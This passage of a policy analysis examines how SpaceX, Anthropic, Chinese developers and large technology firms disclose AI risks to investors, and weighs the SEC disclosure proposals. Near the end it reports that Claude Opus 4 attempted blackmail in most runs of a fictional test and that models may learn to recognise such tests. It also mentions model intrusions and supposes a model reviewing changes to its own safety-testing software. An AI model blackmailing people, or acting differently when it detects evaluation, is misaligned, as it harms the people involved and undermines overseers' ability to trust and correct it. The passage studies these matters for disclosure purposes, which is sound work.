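SpaceX gives no figure for the potential cost of the Irish inquiry. The maximum EU fine is 4% of worldwide revenue, or about $2.3 billion if SpaceX's third-quarter revenue is annualized. The likely fine may be far smaller, but a reader who did not know the law could not work out the maximum from the filing. Anthropic similarly does not tell investors how likely another intrusion is.

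SpaceX writes much more concretely about rockets than about AI. It reports that several Starship test flights, including the twelfth, led the Federal Aviation Administration to declare a mishap, and that the rocket could not fly again until the agency was satisfied. It also says that it usually does not insure its rockets and satellites and bears the whole loss itself. Its discussion of AI regulation mentions "AI deception" only as one item in a list, between sycophancy and consumer protection.

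Regulation probably explains part of the difference. The FAA defines a mishap, decides when one has occurred and makes the result public, so SpaceX would gain little by being vague. No federal agency does the same for AI models, so each developer decides what counts as an incident and how much to write about it.

Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, five months before SpaceX went public. Hong Kong law requires a prospectus to contain enough information for a reasonable person to form a "valid and justifiable opinion" of the shares. Zhipu warned about its place on the US Entity List, which has restricted its access to American technology since January 2025. MiniMax described a copyright suit that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had filed in California over its video generator. As with Starship, these warnings could be specific because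 outside bodies had already made the events public. Anthropic's account is more unusual because it describes the company's own tests rather than events an outside body had made public.

Export controls are a risk for both Zhipu and Anthropic. The US government limits what Zhipu can buy, and in June 2026 it limited whom Anthropic could sell to. An investor who owned both companies to spread political risk would still depend on decisions by the same department in Washington.

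The large technology companies write about AI in more general terms. In its annual report for the year to June 2025, Microsoft warned that AI algorithms or training methods may be flawed, that AI may produce offensive, illegal or inaccurate content, and that incidents could harm individuals or society. These statements would be true of any AI developer. Microsoft can reasonably reply that a model failure threatens a smaller share of its business than of Anthropic's. That justifies a shorter discussion of AI risks, but it doesn't explain why the discussion contains so few facts.

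### What critics say is missing

On 16 June 2026, four days after SpaceX listed, SOC Investment Group complained to the SEC about what SpaceX had left out. SOC advises pension funds linked to trade unions and owned no SpaceX shares. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026), SOC made two main points:

- Most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March, after SpaceX bought the company. SpaceX mentioned neither the departures nor a post in March in which Elon Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up".
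- The departures and the rebuilding should have prompted SpaceX to consider whether xAI's assets had lost value. If they had, it would have to record the loss, which accountants call an impairment. SpaceX did not mention any such test.

SpaceX had told investors that it was still making "changes in personnel" and reorganising its AI business. An investor could not have learned from this that most of xAI's founders had left. The deal had valued xAI at $250 billion, so their departure would probably interest a reasonable investor.

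But newspapers had covered the departures, and Musk's post was public, so SpaceX could argue that both were already part of the total mix of information. The accounting complaint also depends on how SpaceX recorded the acquisition. When one person controls both companies, American accounting rules generally require the buyer to record the acquired company at its existing book values. If SpaceX did so, its accounts would contain far less than $250 billion to write down.

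SOC hoped to find out whether the SEC had raised the same questions. The SEC waits at least 20 business days after a filing takes effect to publish its comments, so its comments on Anthropic's prospectus could appear as early as 17 December 2026, about four weeks after investors bought the shares.

Chakravorti, a business school dean at Tufts University, accepts that Anthropic describes the risks to its shareholders with "unusual zeal", but objects that it mentions harm to anyone else only where that harm might become a cost to the company. Anthropic even warns that people may use its public statements about the dangers of AI against it in court.

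Chakravorti and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks from court cases, investigations and press reports. When Chakravorti compared it with the prospectus, he found that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. His other examples include people in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, and Kenyan workers who had to label traumatic content.

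None of those examples seems to involve Anthropic. The Dutch algorithm was in use years before the company existed, and the Kenyan workers were labelling text for OpenAI. A prospectus that covered every harm by every AI system would be much longer and less useful to investors. Chakravorti's point about skills is stronger, because it could affect Anthropic's revenue. If a hospital's doctors gradually lose the ability to notice a model's mistakes, the hospital may save less money than it expected and cancel its contract.

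Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". It would explain, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule it. The statement could go in a report that Delaware law already requires. A public benefit corporation must tell its shareholders at least every two years how it has served the people its conduct affects. The law doesn't require the company to publish that report or have an outsider check it. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic has so far described its efforts rather than the results.

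### AI risk in 30,000 annual reports

The best evidence on how companies usually disclose AI risks comes from Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* They searched more than 30,000 annual reports by over 7,000 listed companies, covering 2020 to 2024, for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". To check the method, they read a random sample of 385 matches and found only two that were not about AI.

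The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk section rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. Only about a quarter mentioned it in the section describing their business. Some of the others may have been worried about competitors or criminals using AI. Some may have copied language that other companies were adding, since companies averaged fewer than three sentences on AI risk.

To find out what the sentences were about, two of the researchers read 444 of them, from 50 companies. They labelled each one separately and then discussed their disagreements. The table shows the average number of sentences per company in each category:

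| Companies | Legal | Competitive | Reputational | Harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 largest US technology companies | 17 | 11 | 2 | 8 |
| 20 chosen at random | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 20 that had just begun to mention AI, and only as a risk | 9 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

The large technology companies wrote the most, but they tended to attribute harm to others, such as customers who misuse a model, and rarely acknowledged that their own design decisions might contribute. An infrastructure fund run by Blackstone warned more directly that neither it nor the companies it owns could fully check how AI turns inputs into outputs.

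No company in the sample disclosed a risk from dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help make weapons. The ten technology companies in the sample included Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. In May 2024, Alphabet's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published a safety framework that set thresholds for models that could help with biological attacks or hacking. Alphabet's engineers were therefore testing for these dangers, but its annual report for that year did not mention them.

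That gap may be innocent, since Alphabet earned most of its money from advertising and may have judged the danger immaterial to its shareholders. The researchers also read sentences from only 50 companies, and their search could have missed a warning that used none of their terms. Even so, the result gives a sense of how unusual Anthropic's prospectus was two years later.

### AI in prompt reports

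Annual reports are slow, so it also matters what companies disclose between them. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, a policy brief from the Social Science Research Council, collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings that mentioned AI. They came from 1,741 companies and covered the period from November 2022 to September 2025. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, sorted the 7,440 with enough readable text by tone:

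| Tone | Filings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4,952 | 67% |
| Negative | 1,367 | 18% |
| Neutral | 1,121 | 15% |

Companies mostly used Form 8-K to announce contracts and financial results, and rarely mentioned safety. Many filed their AI news under Item 8.01, a voluntary category for events that fit nowhere else. Strauss and colleagues take this as a sign that companies did not know where to put the news. Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet together made only 56 of the filings.

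These numbers do not establish that companies hid incidents. Form 8-K has an item for major contracts but none for AI failures, so the filings would lean towards good news even if every company were honest. Tone is also a rough substitute for content, because a company can describe a recall in positive language. To measure how much is missing, researchers would need an independent record of AI incidents at listed companies to check against the filings.

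### A new item on Form 8-K

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to treat AI as it treated cybersecurity. The agency published non-binding guidance on cyber risks in 2011 and binding rules in 2023. For AI, the guidance would give examples of material incidents, such as a widespread model failure or the loss of another company's model that a product depends on. Binding rules would then require companies to report material AI incidents under a new item on Form 8-K and describe their AI risks and controls in a standing section of Form 10-K.

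A company would have to report a model change or failure only if it had a meaningful effect on the company's operations, customers, legal compliance or financial results. Supporters prefer this test to rules based on a model's abilities because courts and investors already understand materiality.

OpenAI's incident of September 2026 had no known outside victim and led to an 11-day halt to training. If a listed developer had the same incident, no current item on Form 8-K would clearly cover it. Under the proposal, the company would have to report the incident within four business days of deciding that the effect was material.

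The company might decide that the incident was immaterial. On the figures used earlier for a training pause, the delay would cost a developer of Anthropic's size about $200 million, or 0.013% of its value at the offering price. Its lawyers could defend calling that immaterial. They would have a much weaker argument if the incident had exposed a serious fault in the company's safeguards, or if the next model would be three months late. Under the new item, companies would know where to report an incident, but most would still have to judge whether they were required to report it.

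Experience with the cybersecurity item is mixed. Strauss and colleagues think it has worked, because companies now report attacks sooner and in a form that investors can compare. But some companies reported attacks under it before knowing whether the attacks mattered, and in May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to report such attacks under the voluntary category instead. In November 2023, before companies had to comply, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims had failed to report the gang's attack. Banking groups asked the agency in 2025 to abolish the item, partly because early publicity can help attackers. An AI item could create the same problem if a company had to announce a weakness in a model before fixing it.

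The brief also suggests figures that companies could monitor internally to decide when an incident needs a lawyer's attention, such as how often a model produces harmful output and how often users get around its safeguards. Publishing such figures might help investors more than another warning would. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of a fictional test designed to leave the model few other options. That percentage does not predict what the model will do at work, but repeating the test on each new model would at least show whether the behaviour was becoming more common, although models may learn to recognise the test.

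### The Investor Advisory Committee's three disclosures

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created in 2010 to represent investors' views, recommended a milder change in December 2025. It asked the SEC to have companies disclose three things:

1. what they mean by "artificial intelligence";
2. how the board oversees the use of AI, if it does;
3. how they are using AI and what effect it has, if material, with internal operations reported separately from products for consumers.

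The committee argued that companies' AI disclosures were too inconsistent to compare. According to figures it cited, only 15% of S&P 500 companies disclosed anything about how their boards oversaw AI. Its recommendation was meant for all listed companies, most of which buy AI rather than build it, so it has little to do with catastrophes.

The disclosures could still reveal something important about a frontier developer. Suppose that in March 2027 a listed developer makes its own model the main reviewer of changes to its safety-testing software, a job people used to do. No current rule specifically requires the company to tell investors. If the change were material, the third disclosure would require the company to describe it in its next annual report, and the second would show whether any directors were responsible for overseeing it. But investors wouldn't see that report until early 2028,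 and the model might have approved thousands of changes by then.

If each company chooses its own definition of AI, one retailer might count the software that has recommended products on its website for 15 years while another counts only chatbots, and investors could not compare the two. A single official definition would solve that problem but would soon go out of date. The committee's approach at least lets a reader see what each company is counting.

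### The case for relying on materiality

Paul Atkins, who became chair of the SEC in April 2025, opposes a separate disclosure rule for every new technology. In his view, companies must already disclose whatever is material, and that principle works for AI as it did for the internet. He thinks prescriptive rules stay in force after the technology has changed and lead thousands of companies to give standard answers about a subject that hardly matters to them.

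Anthropic's prospectus is good evidence for this position. No rule mentions rogue models or human extinction, yet the company disclosed the intrusions by its models and warned of existential risk. The annual reports for 2024 are evidence against it, because under the same materiality principle, ten of the largest technology companies wrote nothing about dangerous capabilities that some of them were already testing for. Companies seem to disclose in detail when AI is their whole business and they are about to take on new shareholders, and much less when AI is one division of a large, established company.

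Atkins also wants shorter risk sections. In early 2026 he suggested that companies should not have to repeat risks common to most businesses, and that a safe harbour could protect companies that leave out the effects of widely known events. If companies feared lawsuits less, they might stop adding warnings that serve only to protect them.

If the risk section were a third as long, more people would find Anthropic's November warning that it might soon reach its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The current rules made the warning public, but readers could easily miss one sentence among roughly 70,000 words. Even the required two-page summary had to cover 93 pages of risks.

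The safe harbour would need careful wording. Suppose a competitor's model causes a widely reported disaster, and a developer leaves it out of its next annual report. Only the developer knows that its own model failed the same safety test. A safe harbour that covered the disaster and all its effects could protect the developer from a claim over the most important omission, the failed test, while one limited to effects that most companies share would not.

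If materiality were the only test, investors would also learn of the invented developer's 11-day pause slowly, if at all. If the pause began on 20 September, a large listed company's next regular report would be its Form 10-Q, due by 9 November. If the company reported every six months instead of every three, as President Trump has proposed allowing, its next regular report would be the annual one, due around 1 March. Strauss and colleagues accept less frequent regular reports, provided companies must report important events more promptly.

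Atkins argues that lighter rules would persuade more companies to go public. The number of listed American companies fell from over 8,000 in 1996 to about 4,000 in 2024. Critics reply that companies stay private mainly because they can now raise almost unlimited money without listing. The AI developers fit the critics' explanation better. SpaceX and Anthropic carried out the largest offerings in history under the existing rules, and the cost of writing a 240,000-word filing is trivial compared with $75 billion. The cost of disclosure matters much more to a company raising $50 million.

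### Where the proposals stand

The SEC is moving towards fewer requirements. In January 2026 Atkins opened a review of Regulation S-K, which contains Item 105. In May the agency proposed letting more than 80% of listed companies disclose less, and letting nearly all newly listed companies use a shorter registration form to sell further shares. On 13 November it proposed the biggest change to its executive pay disclosure rules since 2006, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026), but that proposal does not cover risk factors.

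| Idea | Who would have to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident item on Form 8-K | SEC | No proposed rule |
| The committee's three disclosures | SEC | Recommended in December 2025, no proposed rule |
| Shorter risk sections and a safe harbour | SEC | Under review, no proposed text for Item 105 |
| Public Risk Statement | The companies themselves | No developer seems to have adopted it |

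The SEC proposals in the table would not require OpenAI to file anything, because it is still private. Strauss and colleagues therefore want to reverse parts of the JOBS Act as well. When counting a company's shareholders, regulators would include the people behind an investment fund instead of treating the fund as one shareholder. A company would also have to report publicly once it had raised a set amount in private sales, for example $1 billion over its lifetime.

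With that limit, OpenAI would have had to start reporting in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion, and Anthropic in about 2023. The public would have had audited accounts and risk factors from both companies for most of the period when they became important. But in 2019 OpenAI had only about 100 employees and almost no revenue, so public reporting would have been a heavy burden. It might also have shown competitors how much the company was spending on computing power. With a limit of $10 billion, OpenAI would not have had to report until 2023, when ChatGPT already had about 100 million users.
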